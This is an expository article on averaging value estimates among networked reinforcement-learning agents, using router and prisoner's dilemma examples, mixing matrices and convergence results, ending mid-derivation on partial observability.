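# Averaging Value Functions Among Networked Learning Agents: When It Helps Cooperation and When It Hurts

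## Learning agents, value estimates and averaging over a network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect what the others observe and earn. Often no central computer oversees the agents, but they can still cooperate if each one exchanges numbers with the agents within its reach and averages those it receives with its own. These numbers are usually value estimates, which are forecasts of future reward. Averaging can speed up learning or give the agents a common objective, but it can also do damage when the estimates are not comparable.

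The running example is a network of wireless routers. Lee, He and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, treat each router as an agent that can forward a data packet to a neighbour, send an acknowledgement to the previous router, or drop the packet. A router earns a reward of 1 when it receives an acknowledgement and 0 otherwise. It sees only its own reward, but the network's performance depends on the rewards of all routers. A router's reward and the network's performance can conflict. For example, Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, describe routers that must weigh the route with the fewest hops against the risk of overflowing popular links.

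Rewards can be private for other reasons too. Robots working in separate areas earn different rewards because they do different jobs. Electricity producers that must jointly decide how much power to generate have good reason to hide their costs from one another.

### What a single agent learns

Let $s_t$ be the state of the environment at time step $t$ (for the routers, the queues and the working links), $a_t$ the action, and $r_{t+1}$ the reward that follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state:

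$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_t = s).$$

The value function $V$ is the reward an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows the policy. The function $Q$ fixes the first action as well:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a\Big].$$

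The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a router that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a value of 10.

No agent can wait for ever to add up its rewards. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets round this by using the agent's own forecast for the next state in place of everything that has yet to happen. The TD target is the reward just received plus that discounted forecast, and the TD error is the gap between the target and the current estimate:

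$$y_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad \delta_t = y_t - V(s_t).$$

The critic is the part of the agent that stores the estimates, and it moves each one a small step of size $\alpha$ towards its target:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\, \delta_t.$$

Suppose a router's estimate for the current state is 9, it earns a reward of 1, and its estimate for the next state is 10. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the error is 1, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 9.1. When there are too many states to list, the critic is a function with adjustable weights, often a neural network, and the router uses the same error to adjust the weights.

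The actor is the part that chooses actions. Its own weights $\theta$ determine the policy, and a common update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\beta$ is a step size and the gradient term points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. A positive TD error means that things went better than the critic forecast, so the action becomes more probable; a negative error makes it rarer. Some methods, such as Q-learning, have no separate actor and simply pick the action with the highest estimated $Q$. Either way, an agent finds out about the long-run effects of its actions through its value estimates, and it therefore learns to increase whatever return those estimates describe.

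### The individual value and the team value

With $N$ agents in one environment, each agent $i$ has its own reward $r^i$ and its own individual value, the expected discounted sum of $r^i$ alone. The team value counts everybody's rewards, through their mean at each time step:

$$V^i(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r^i_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big], \qquad \bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r^i_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N V^i(s).$$

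The last equality holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. It requires all the $V^i$ to refer to the same state and the same set of policies, since the reward router A can expect depends on what B and C do. Some authors use the sum of rewards instead of the mean. The two differ only by the constant factor $N$, so the same policies are optimal under both.

For example, in a network of three routers, A, B and C, A might have two routes for its packets. On the short route, A always gets its acknowledgement, but its traffic overloads links that B and C need, and they get none. On the longer route, A gets an acknowledgement eight times out of ten, and B and C always get theirs. A's own expected reward per step is 1 on the short route and 0.8 on the longer one, while the team average is 0.33 on the short route and 0.93 on the longer one. If A's critic estimates A's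 individual value, A will correctly learn to take the short route, which maximizes its own reward.

A could in principle do better for the team without controlling any other agent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* that each agent can find the direction in which to change its own policy to raise the team's return, provided it has a good estimate of the team's $Q$. But that estimate depends on the rewards of all the agents, and A sees only its own. If every agent received the same reward, A's own reward would be enough, because the individual and team values would coincide.

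### From independent to centralised learning

The simplest response is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent method on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Amato (2024) points out in *(A Partial Survey of) Decentralized, Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that any single-agent method can be used. But because the other agents are learning too, each agent's environment keeps changing, and its estimates reflect what the others were doing during training. Independent Q-learning may never converge for this reason, although it often performs well in practice. Private rewards are a separate difficulty, because router A would still settle on the short route even if learning were stable.

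Centralised training is the opposite extreme, in which one computer sees every agent's observations, actions and rewards. After training, the computer may keep directing the agents or give each one a policy to follow alone. Private rewards are no longer an obstacle, because the computer can average them directly. But this approach scales poorly, since ten routers with five possible actions each have almost ten million joint actions. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, add that a central controller concentrates all the traffic in one place and brings down the whole system if it fails. In many applications, installing one is impossible.

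Networked learning falls between these extremes. Each agent learns from its own experience, as an independent learner does, but also exchanges some quantity with its neighbours during training. How close the method comes to either extreme depends on what the agents exchange and how thoroughly they mix it.

### The communication graph and the consensus step

In a communication graph, each node is an agent, and an edge joins two agents that can exchange messages directly. The graph need not match the routes that packets take, and its edges can change as radio links fail or robots move. The graph is connected if a chain of edges leads from any agent to any other.

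In one consensus step, each agent replaces its number $x_i$ by a weighted average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers:

$$x_i(k+1) = \sum_{j=1}^N W_{ij}\, x_j(k).$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is the share of agent $j$'s value estimate in agent $i$'s average, and it is zero if the two are not neighbours. These weights form the mixing matrix $W$. The averaging rule is much older than its use in machine learning. *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (Chen, Michelusi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to DeGroot's model of how a group of people reaches a common opinion.

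Let routers A, B and C stand in a line, so that B can reach both of the others while A and C cannot reach each other. They hold the numbers 9, 3 and 0, and they use the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first round, A computes 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 3 = 7, B computes 1/3 × (9 + 3 + 0) = 4, and C computes 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1. Further rounds give the following values.

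| Rounds completed | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 4 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.08 | 4 | 3.92 | 4 |

A and C never exchange messages, but A's 9 reaches C through B. From the first round on, the distance between each end router and the mean shrinks by a third per round. This rate comes from the matrix, whose eigenvalues are 1, 2/3 and 0. The second largest in absolute value determines how fast the routers approach agreement in the long run.

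The mean stays at 4 because $W$ is doubly stochastic, which means that it has no negative entries and that its rows and its columns each sum to one. The rows ensure that agents who already agree go on agreeing. The columns preserve the mean. A's column shows where its 9 goes in the first round: 6 stays with A, 3 goes to B and nothing goes to C. Because the shares add up to one, the step moves the total around without creating or losing any of it:

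$$\sum_i x_i(k+1) = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i W_{ij}\Big) x_j(k) = \sum_j x_j(k).$$

Rules that look just as fair can fail this test. Suppose each router takes the plain average of its own number and its neighbours', so A and C use weights of one half and B uses thirds. The rows still sum to one, but the columns sum to 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6. The routers again reach agreement, but on 27/7, or about 3.86, because B's starting number counts for 3/7 of the result and A's and C's for 2/7 each. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) proves that, in general, each starting number counts in proportion to the size of that agent's neighbourhood. If the numbers stood for rewards, the routers would be pursuing an objective that favours B only because B is in the middle.

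Double stochasticity does not by itself guarantee agreement. Two agents that swap numbers at every step preserve the mean but never agree. A connected graph rules out such cases if every agent also gives some weight to its own number.

The mixing matrix can also set where agents fall on the scale from independent to centralised learning. In *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler (2025) apply the consensus step to the weights of the agents' critics. If $W$ is the identity matrix, each agent keeps its own critic and learns independently. If every entry is $1/N$, all agents end the step with the same critic, which Bolliger and colleagues regard as effectively centralised learning. The comparison is limited, though, because routers with identical critics still see only their own queues, whereas a central computer would see all of them. Varela and colleagues,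 who average TD targets, instead vary the number of averaging rounds. Zero rounds give independent learners, and enough rounds bring the agents close to full cooperation.

### Two reasons to average

The average of 9, 3 and 0 is 4 whatever the numbers represent, and they can represent two quite different things.

Suppose first that each router runs in its own separate copy of the same network, with the same policy and rewards, and has watched only a few packets. Then 9, 3 and 0 are noisy guesses at the same quantity, and their average, 4, is likely to be a better guess than any of them because it pools the routers' samples. In *Variance-Reduced Q-Learning over Static and Time-Varying Networks*, Maity, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed this benefit for $N$ agents that each draw $T$ independent samples for every state and action of one common decision problem. Ignoring logarithmic factors,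 the error falls as $1/\sqrt{NT}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a single agent, so a hundred agents reduce it to a tenth. Pooling may need very little communication. In *One-Shot Averaging for Distributed TD(λ) Under Markov Sampling*, Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky (2024) showed that $N$ agents that learn separately and average once, at the end, can evaluate a policy $N$ times faster than one agent if the required accuracy is high enough.

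The gain depends on the agents having separate samples. In *Distributed TD(0) with Almost No Communication*, Liu and Olshevsky (2021) obtained the $N$-fold speed-up for agents with their own copies of the environment. For agents that share one environment, their guarantee only matches the known speed of a single learner. This is expected, because agents that all observe the same transitions have only one sample of each between them.

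When the three routers are again in one network with private rewards, A's estimate of 9, B's of 3 and C's of 0 can all be exactly right. Averaging combines their different rewards into one team objective, and the result, 4, is correct for the team but wrong as a forecast of any router's own return. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this situation. In its method, each agent estimates the team-average reward and the team value, and the agents bring these estimates into agreement over the network, because with private rewards no agent can calculate either alone.

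If the agents hold their policies fixed and learn for longer without any exchange, noisy estimates of the same quantity move closer together, while correct estimates of different returns stay just as far apart. The two cases also lead to different behaviour. If many copies of router A pooled their samples of A's own return, they would agree more confidently than any one copy could alone that the short route is better, whereas a critic that estimates the team's return would send A's packets the longer way.

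## How averaging turns private rewards into an estimate of the team's value

Router A sees only its own rewards, but it can learn a critic for the team's return by combining ordinary TD learning with a consensus step. In their 2019 review of networked learning, Zhang and colleagues trace the use of consensus for this purpose to 2009 work on distributed robots, which did not prove convergence. They say the first convergence proof was for a method called QD-learning.

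### QD-learning

*QD-Learning* (Kar, Moura and Poor, 2012) studies agents that observe a system while a remote controller chooses the actions. Each action affects the next state and the costs of all the agents. In one example, a building has a central thermostat and temperature sensors in many places, and the controller's goal is to keep the average squared deviation from the desired temperature low. Each sensor has access to the building's state and the controller's latest action, but only to its own cost. The sensors may lack the energy and bandwidth to report every cost to a central computer.

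In QD-learning, each agent $i$ instead keeps its own table of $Q$-values, with one entry for every state and action. Whenever the system visits state $s$ and the controller takes action $a$, agent $i$ updates that entry:

$$Q^i(s,a) \leftarrow Q^i(s,a) - \kappa \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i}\big(Q^i(s,a) - Q^j(s,a)\big) + \alpha\Big(c^i + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^i(s',a') - Q^i(s,a)\Big).$$

$\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s current neighbours, $c^i$ is its own cost and $s'$ is the next state. The term with $\alpha$ is the ordinary Q-learning step, with a minimum in place of a maximum because costs are negative rewards. The term with $\kappa$ pulls the estimate towards the neighbours' estimates. For routers A, B and C in a line with estimates 9, 3 and 0, setting $\kappa = 1/3$ gives 7, 4 and 1, as the mixing matrix did in the earlier example. The pull leaves the mean unchanged because any two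 neighbours move towards each other by equal amounts.

Both step sizes shrink as visits accumulate, but the learning step $\alpha$ must shrink faster than $\kappa$, the strength of the pull, so that the pull eventually dominates. In their simulation, Kar and colleagues made $\alpha$ proportional to $1/k$ and $\kappa$ proportional to $1/k^{0.2}$, where $k$ counts the visits to a state and action. By the thousandth visit, the learning step is a thousandth of its original size, while the pull still has a quarter of its original strength. Each new cost therefore disturbs the agents' agreement less and less, and its effect has time to spread through the network before the next one matters.

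Under these conditions, every agent's table converges with probability 1 to the optimal $Q$-values for the network-average cost. The theorem requires the system to visit every state and action infinitely often. The network may be disconnected at every moment, as long as it is connected on average over its random link failures. Kar and colleagues tested the method on a problem with only two states and two actions, using 40 agents on a ring whose links each failed half the time. The agents reached agreement and converged almost as fast as centralised Q-learning.

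QD-learning has two limitations for routers. Its agents do not act, and if they did, a table would be impractical because it would need an entry for every joint action.

### Two actor-critic algorithms

The 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues filled both gaps by giving each agent its own actor and replacing the table with a critic that has a modest number of weights. The agents maximize the long-run average team reward per step, without discounting. The value of a state or action is then the extra reward the team can expect to collect after it, compared with earning the average at every step. Each agent subtracts a running average reward $\mu^i$ in its TD error instead of applying a discount factor.

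In the algorithm with a $Q$ critic, agent $i$ has critic weights $w^i$ and actor weights $\theta^i$. At each time step, the agent does the following.

1. It receives its reward and updates its running average: $\mu^i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\mu^i + \alpha r^i$.
2. It observes the next state $s'$, draws its own next action, sees the next joint action $a'$, and computes its TD error, $\delta^i = r^i - \mu^i + Q(s',a';w^i) - Q(s,a;w^i)$, using the old value of $\mu^i$.
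3. It takes an ordinary critic step: $\tilde w^i = w^i + \alpha\,\delta^i\,\nabla_w Q(s,a;w^i)$.
4. It estimates how much its own action helped the team, given the actions $a^{-i}$ of the others: $A^i = Q(s,a;w^i) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid s)\,Q(s,b,a^{-i};w^i)$.
5. It adjusts its actor: $\theta^i \leftarrow \theta^i + \beta A^i\,\nabla \log \pi^i(a^i \mid s)$.
6. It sends $\tilde w^i$ to its neighbours and replaces its critic weights by the weighted average $w^i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\,\tilde w^j$.

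The quantity in step 4 compares the value of the chosen action with the average value of the agent's actions, with everyone else's actions fixed. Suppose router A picks each of its two routes half the time, and the choice has no effect beyond the current step. The team-average reward is 0.33 on the short route and 0.93 on the longer one, so A's average is 0.63. A correct team critic gives the short route an advantage of −0.3 and the longer route +0.3, and A's actor shifts towards the longer route. A needs to see B's and C's actions but does not need to know their policies.

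The other algorithm uses a $V$ critic, which depends only on the state and so doesn't need the next joint action. Its TD error could in principle replace $A^i$ in the actor step, but each agent computes that error from its own reward. Even with a perfect team critic, agent A would combine its private current reward with the team's future value. In the routing example, the choice affects only the current step, so the TD error would be higher on the short route, where A's reward is 1 instead of 0.8, and A would learn the selfish choice.

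Zhang and colleagues solved this by having the agents learn a model of the team-average reward as well. Each agent holds a function $\bar R(s,a;\lambda^i)$ with weights $\lambda^i$, fits it to its own reward, and averages the weights with its neighbours:

$$\tilde\lambda^i = \lambda^i + \alpha\big[r^i - \bar R(s,a;\lambda^i)\big]\nabla_\lambda \bar R(s,a;\lambda^i), \qquad \lambda^i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\,\tilde\lambda^j.$$

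The model settles on the mean because the number with the smallest total squared distance to several targets is their mean. The critic still learns from the agent's own reward, but the actor uses an error in which the modelled team reward takes its place:

$$\tilde\delta^i = \bar R(s,a;\lambda^i) - \mu^i + V(s';v^i) - V(s;v^i).$$

In this version the agents average the critic weights $v^i$, the reward-model weights $\lambda^i$ and the running averages $\mu^i$. In the linear simulation described below, a message held 16 numbers, compared with 10 for the $Q$ version.

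### Why the agents learn the team value

The critic steps in both algorithms use only private rewards. The team's reward comes from the averaging. With a linear critic, the proof takes a few lines and is simplest in the discounted form.

Let the critic be $V(s;w) = \phi(s)^\top w$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers that describe the state, such as queue lengths, and $w$ is a list of weights. All agents see the same $s$ and $s'$, use the same description $\phi$ and have the same step size. Agent $i$'s own step is

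$$\tilde w^i = w^i + \alpha\big[r^i + \gamma\phi(s')^\top w^i - \phi(s)^\top w^i\big]\phi(s).$$

It then averages, and its new weights are $\sum_j W_{ij}\tilde w^j$. Let $\bar w$ be the mean of all the agents' weights before the step and $\bar r$ the team-average reward. The mean after the step is

$$\bar w_{\text{new}} = \frac1N\sum_i\sum_j W_{ij}\,\tilde w^j = \frac1N\sum_j \tilde w^j = \bar w + \alpha\big[\bar r + \gamma\phi(s')^\top \bar w - \phi(s)^\top \bar w\big]\phi(s).$$

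The second equality holds because the columns of $W$ sum to one. The third holds because the TD error is linear in the reward and in the weights, so the mean of the agents' TD errors equals the TD error computed from their mean reward and mean weights. The result is exactly the TD update a single learner would make if it received the team-average reward. This is true at every step, however much the agents' weights differ.

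But no agent holds $\bar w$, so the agents' estimates must also stay close to it. Each averaging step shrinks their distance from $\bar w$, and each new round of private rewards pulls them apart again by an amount proportional to $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the distance does too.

Both effects appear with the routers. Suppose A keeps to the short route, so the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0 at every step. The state never changes, and every critic has a single weight that starts at 0. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and suppose the routers average once per step with the matrix from the earlier example.

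| Updates | A | B | C | Mean | A without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.21 | 2.11 | 2.02 | 2.11 | 6.34 |
| 500 | 3.41 | 3.31 | 3.21 | 3.31 | 9.93 |
| Limit | 3.43 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 10 |

The team value is 0.33/(1 − 0.9) = 3.33, and the mean estimate converges to it. A's estimate stays 0.10 too high because A receives a new reward at every step, before the network has finished spreading the previous ones. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the gap would be 0.01. On the longer route, A's expected estimate would settle at 9.31 with averaging and at 8 without. A therefore ranks the longer route first with averaging (9.31 against 3.43) and the short route first without it (10 against 8).

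The derivation also depends on the agents using equal step sizes and on the columns of $W$ summing to one. If A used twice the step size of B and C, its reward would count about twice as much in the common estimate. If the columns did not sum to one, the estimate would favour some agents' rewards, as in the earlier example of plain neighbourhood averages. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the column condition slightly. They require the rows always to sum to one, but the columns to do so only on average over random link failures, which adds noise to the mean without biasing it.

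The method gives the agents only limited privacy, although Zhang and colleagues also conclude that it preserves privacy because the agents never transmit their rewards or policies. If every agent averages with every other agent using equal weights, they all start each step with the same $w$, and each receives everyone's $\tilde w^j$. Any agent can then compute $\tilde w^j - w$, which equals $\alpha\delta^j\phi(s)$, and work out $\delta^j$ and then the reward $r^j$. This is harder on sparser networks, because an agent does not know its neighbours' starting weights.

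### What Zhang and colleagues proved and tested

The convergence proofs also analyze the mean and the distances from it separately. They assume that every agent sees the global state and the joint action, that the critics are linear, that rewards are bounded, that every policy gives every action nonzero probability, and that the network is connected on average. The actors must also learn on a slower timescale than the critics, so that each critic in effect evaluates fixed policies.

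For fixed policies, every agent's critic converges with probability 1 to the weights that ordinary TD learning would reach if it used all the rewards. When the actors learn too, the policies converge to a point where the estimated gradients vanish. This point is close to a local optimum of the team's return if the linear critic can represent the true values well. If it cannot, the gradient estimates are biased, and more communication does not help. Single-agent actor-critic methods with general linear critics have the same limitation.

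The first simulation had 20 agents with two actions each, giving about a million joint actions, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states. Mean rewards varied between agents, from 0 to 4. The communication links changed at random at every step, and on average about a fifth of all possible links were active. Both algorithms reached the same long-run team reward as centralised versions with access to every agent's reward. The critics reached consensus long before the policies settled, but they approached their final values more slowly than the centralised critics did.

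In the second simulation, which used neural networks with one hidden layer of 24 units, ten agents moved within a square, each towards its own landmark. An agent's reward fell with distance from its landmark and with collisions, and was scaled by a random factor between 0 and 2. The return came close to that of centralised learning but rose slightly more slowly. The $V$ version tended to have a higher return than the $Q$ version, with less variance. These results were encouraging because the proofs do not cover neural critics.

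However, both simulations compared the algorithms only with centralised learners. The results therefore show how little the agents lost by having no central computer, but not how much they gained from averaging. In the navigation task the gain may have been small, because an agent's reward depended mostly on its own movement. Independent learners could probably have learned to reach their landmarks too, differing mainly in how they treated collisions.

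### Where the derivation breaks

The derivation requires all agents to describe the same state in the same way. If each agent sees only part of the state, there is no common $\phi(s)$ to factor out, a case the next section covers. Even when every agent sees the full state, the result can fail to be exact in two ways.

The first is a critic that is not linear in its weights. An example is a neural network with two weights, $V(x) = u\tanh(vx)$. If one agent has $u = v = 1$ and another has $u = v = -1$, both networks compute the same function because the minus signs cancel. But averaging their weights gives $u = v = 0$, and a network with those weights outputs zero everywhere. Larger networks have many more weight settings that compute the same function, since swapping two hidden units with all their connections changes the weights but not the output.

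Even when the weights are less dramatically mismatched, the mean no longer follows a TD update exactly. It moves by

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \delta^i\,\nabla_w V(s;w^i),$$

and each gradient now depends on that agent's own weights. But if all the agents have identical weights before the step, the gradient is the same for everyone, and the sum again reduces to the TD update on $\bar r$. Agents that start from the same weights and average thoroughly after every plain gradient step therefore learn the team value even with a neural critic. The error comes from disagreement, so common starting weights and frequent averaging matter far more for neural critics than for linear ones.

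The other way to lose the exact result is to take a maximum, as Q-learning does. Suppose that two routers have the values (4, 0) and (0, 4) for the same two joint actions. The team's value is 2 for either action, so the maximum of the average is 2. But if each router takes the maximum of its own values before they average, both get 4, and so does the average. The figure of 4 is what the team would get if both routers could have their preferred action at once, which is impossible. In general,

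$$\frac1N\sum_i \max_a Q^i(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \frac1N\sum_i Q^i(s,a),$$

so the error always makes the team's prospects look better than they are. It can also grow as agents build each estimate on the next one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an excess of 2 in the next state's value adds 1.8 to the target, and if the same gap arose in every state, the estimates would end up 18 too high.

Agreement removes this error. If the two routers first mix their values with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, they hold (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the average of the maxima falls to 3. If they agree fully, both hold (2, 2) and the error is gone. QD-learning relies on this agreement. Kar and colleagues prove that the mean of the agents' tables follows Q-learning on the average cost, plus an error term whose size is at most a constant times the agents' distance from their mean. The pull toward agreement increasingly outweighs the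 learning step, which drives that distance to zero. A fixed learning step combined with weak averaging would leave some of the error.

Actor-critic methods avoid the problem because they evaluate the policies the agents are following. In the $Q$ version, every agent looks up the value of the same next action, the one the agents took, and averaging values for one fixed action is linear.

Fitted Q-iteration, a batch method in which the agents repeatedly fit a common $Q$-function to a fixed set of recorded transitions, also uses a maximum. The 2019 review by Zhang and colleagues describes a networked version in which each agent computes its target as its private reward plus the discounted maximum of its own current estimate. The agents then solve the fitting problem together over the network. They can run only a limited number of averaging rounds, so they do not agree exactly, and the remaining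 disagreement carries over into the next targets. The review reports bounds on how this error spreads from one iteration to the next and notes that the error is worse with nonlinear functions, since the agents can rarely find the best fit.

### Reformulating the problem as joint optimisation

Another line of work replaced the TD step with an optimisation problem that the agents solve together. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Double Averaging Primal-Dual Optimization* (2018), Wai, Yang and colleagues considered agents that evaluate a fixed joint policy from $M$ recorded transitions. Each agent sees all the states and actions but only its own rewards. The agents look for the linear critic with the smallest projected Bellman error, which measures the part of the gap between the critic's forecasts and their TD targets that a linear critic could correct. Each agent can define its own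 version of this error by using its own reward in place of the team's, and the same weights minimise both the average of these private errors and the team's error.

The method is called "primal-dual" because it rewrites each error function as a maximisation over extra variables. This turns the function into a sum over individual transitions, so each update can use one transition at a time. The agents average both their critic weights and their estimates of the whole team's gradient, which is the direction in which the critic should move. At each step, an agent averages its gradient estimate with its neighbours' and adds the difference between its newest gradient for the current transition and the one it stored when it last used that transition. The estimate therefore averages over both agents and past data. Because A no longer corrects its critic with its private error alone, this also removes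 the kind of disagreement seen in the router table, where A stayed 0.10 above the mean.

As a result, Wai and colleagues could use fixed step sizes and still prove that both the error and the disagreement shrink by at least a constant factor per step. That factor can be extremely close to 1, with a gap of order $1/M^3$ when there are many more transitions than agents. In practice the method converged much faster. Wai and colleagues tested it on 5,000 transitions from a standard task in which a car must climb out of a valley, splitting each reward at random among 10 agents. With regularisation, which penalises large weights, the agents converged about as fast as SAGA, a strong centralised method. Without it they were slower than SAGA but still faster than two other centralised methods. Each agent had to store 3 million numbers, and the result covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy.

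Qu, Mannor and colleagues (2019), in *Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the primal-dual approach to learning policies with neural networks. They added a small bonus for randomness to the team's objective. The optimal value function and policies then satisfy the following equation for every state and every joint action:

$$V(s) = \frac1N\sum_i r^i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] - \lambda\sum_i \log \pi^i(a^i \mid s),$$

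where $\lambda$ now sets the size of the bonus. The equation contains no maximum, so it avoids the bias from averaging maxima. And because it holds for all actions, the agents can learn from old data that they collected under earlier policies. Each agent computes its own part of the equation from its private reward and the logarithm of its own action's probability. The agents average the weights of their value functions and of an auxiliary function that the primal-dual method needs, but they keep their policies to themselves.

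Qu and colleagues proved that value propagation with nonlinear functions converges at a rate of $1/T$ over $T$ training steps. The proof assumes a fixed set of data, an accurate solution for the auxiliary function at each step, and functions whose gradients change smoothly. The last assumption excludes networks with the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Even under these assumptions, value propagation may converge to a poor local solution, so the agents may not find the best policies.

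### What later work has proved

The early work established the basic method, but its guarantees for QD-learning and the linear actor-critic algorithms were asymptotic, so they didn't show how quickly the agents would converge. According to the 2019 review, two papers that year bounded the error of networked TD learning after a finite number of steps. The first required independent samples and an extra step to keep the weights within limits, and the second needed neither. Other work extended the actor-critic algorithms to continuous actions and to data from other policies. The review still listed neural critics and partial observability as open theoretical problems.

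In *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence*, Dai, Mo and colleagues (2025) presented an algorithm in which agents average the weights of their ReLU neural critics over a network whose links can be one-way and can change over time. Each agent then updates its own neural policy alone. They proved global convergence for both the critics' evaluation of the joint policy and the team's return, which is a stronger kind of result than convergence to a point where learning stops. In a simulated robot path-planning task, the algorithm achieved a return close to that of a centralised algorithm.

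Dai and colleagues avoid the problem in the $\tanh$ example by keeping the critic's weights within a small distance of a random starting point, and their proof depends on this restriction. In a wide network, small changes to many weights can change the output substantially, yet the output stays almost linear in the weights within this small region. The linear derivation therefore holds approximately, and the agents cannot drift to distant weights that compute the same function. In practice, networks often move much further from their starting weights, so the theorem does not directly cover them. The theorem also keeps the 2018 assumption that every agent sees the global state and the actions of all the others.

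## Averaging critic parameters compared with averaging estimates of the team's return

The guarantees for parameter averaging require agents to observe much more than many of them can. A robot, for example, has only its sensor readings. Under partial observability, averaging the critics' weights generally no longer gives an estimate of the team value, and some newer methods average the agents' TD targets instead. The two approaches differ even in a game with two agents and no states.

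### Averaging in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. The team does best when both cooperate, but each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Suppose each agent sees only its own action and reward, and keeps one value for each of its two actions. Nothing follows the game, so the value of an action is its expected reward. While both agents cooperate half the time, agent 1's values are

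$$Q^1(\text{cooperate}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 1.5, \qquad Q^1(\text{defect}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 3.$$

Agent 2 is in the same position and has the same values. Parameter averaging therefore leaves both tables unchanged, and both agents learn to defect. Averaging would not prevent this even if the tables differed. If the agents cooperate with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the value of defection in the mean table exceeds that of cooperation by $1 + (p_1 + p_2)/2$, which is always positive.

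Now let the agents average their two rewards after each game and learn from the result. With no next state, the reward is the whole TD target, so this is target averaging. Both agents record 3 after mutual cooperation, 2.5 when one of them defects, and 1 after mutual defection. Agent 1's values become

$$Q^1(\text{cooperate}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2.5 = 2.75, \qquad Q^1(\text{defect}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 2.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1.75.$$

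Cooperation now has the higher value whatever the other agent does, because its advantage is $1.5 - p$ when the other agent cooperates with probability $p$.

Parameter averaging fails here because the entries it combines describe different events. Each agent's entry for cooperating holds what that agent earns when it cooperates itself. To estimate the team's average return from its own cooperation, agent 1 needs to know what agent 2 earns when agent 1 cooperates, which is ½ × 3 + ½ × 5 = 4. Averaging this with agent 1's own return of 1.5 gives the correct value, 2.75. Agent 2 has no entry with the value 4, because it cannot see what agent 1 did. Averaging the two agents' rewards from the same game solves this problem, since both rewards result from the same pair of actions.

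If the agents could see both actions, each could keep a table with four entries.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Agent 1's table | Agent 2's table | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row now describes the same event for both agents, so parameter averaging gives the correct team values. From the last column, agent 1 again gets 2.75 for cooperating and 1.75 for defecting. The original algorithms of Zhang and colleagues rely on this match, which is why they need every agent to observe the joint action as well as the state.

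### What each kind of averaging estimates under partial observability

The same mismatch arises with observations. Let $o^i$ be what agent $i$ observes, and let all agents use a linear critic $V(o; w) = \phi(o)^\top w$ with the same current weights $\bar w$. After each agent takes a TD step on its own reward and they all average, the mean weights are

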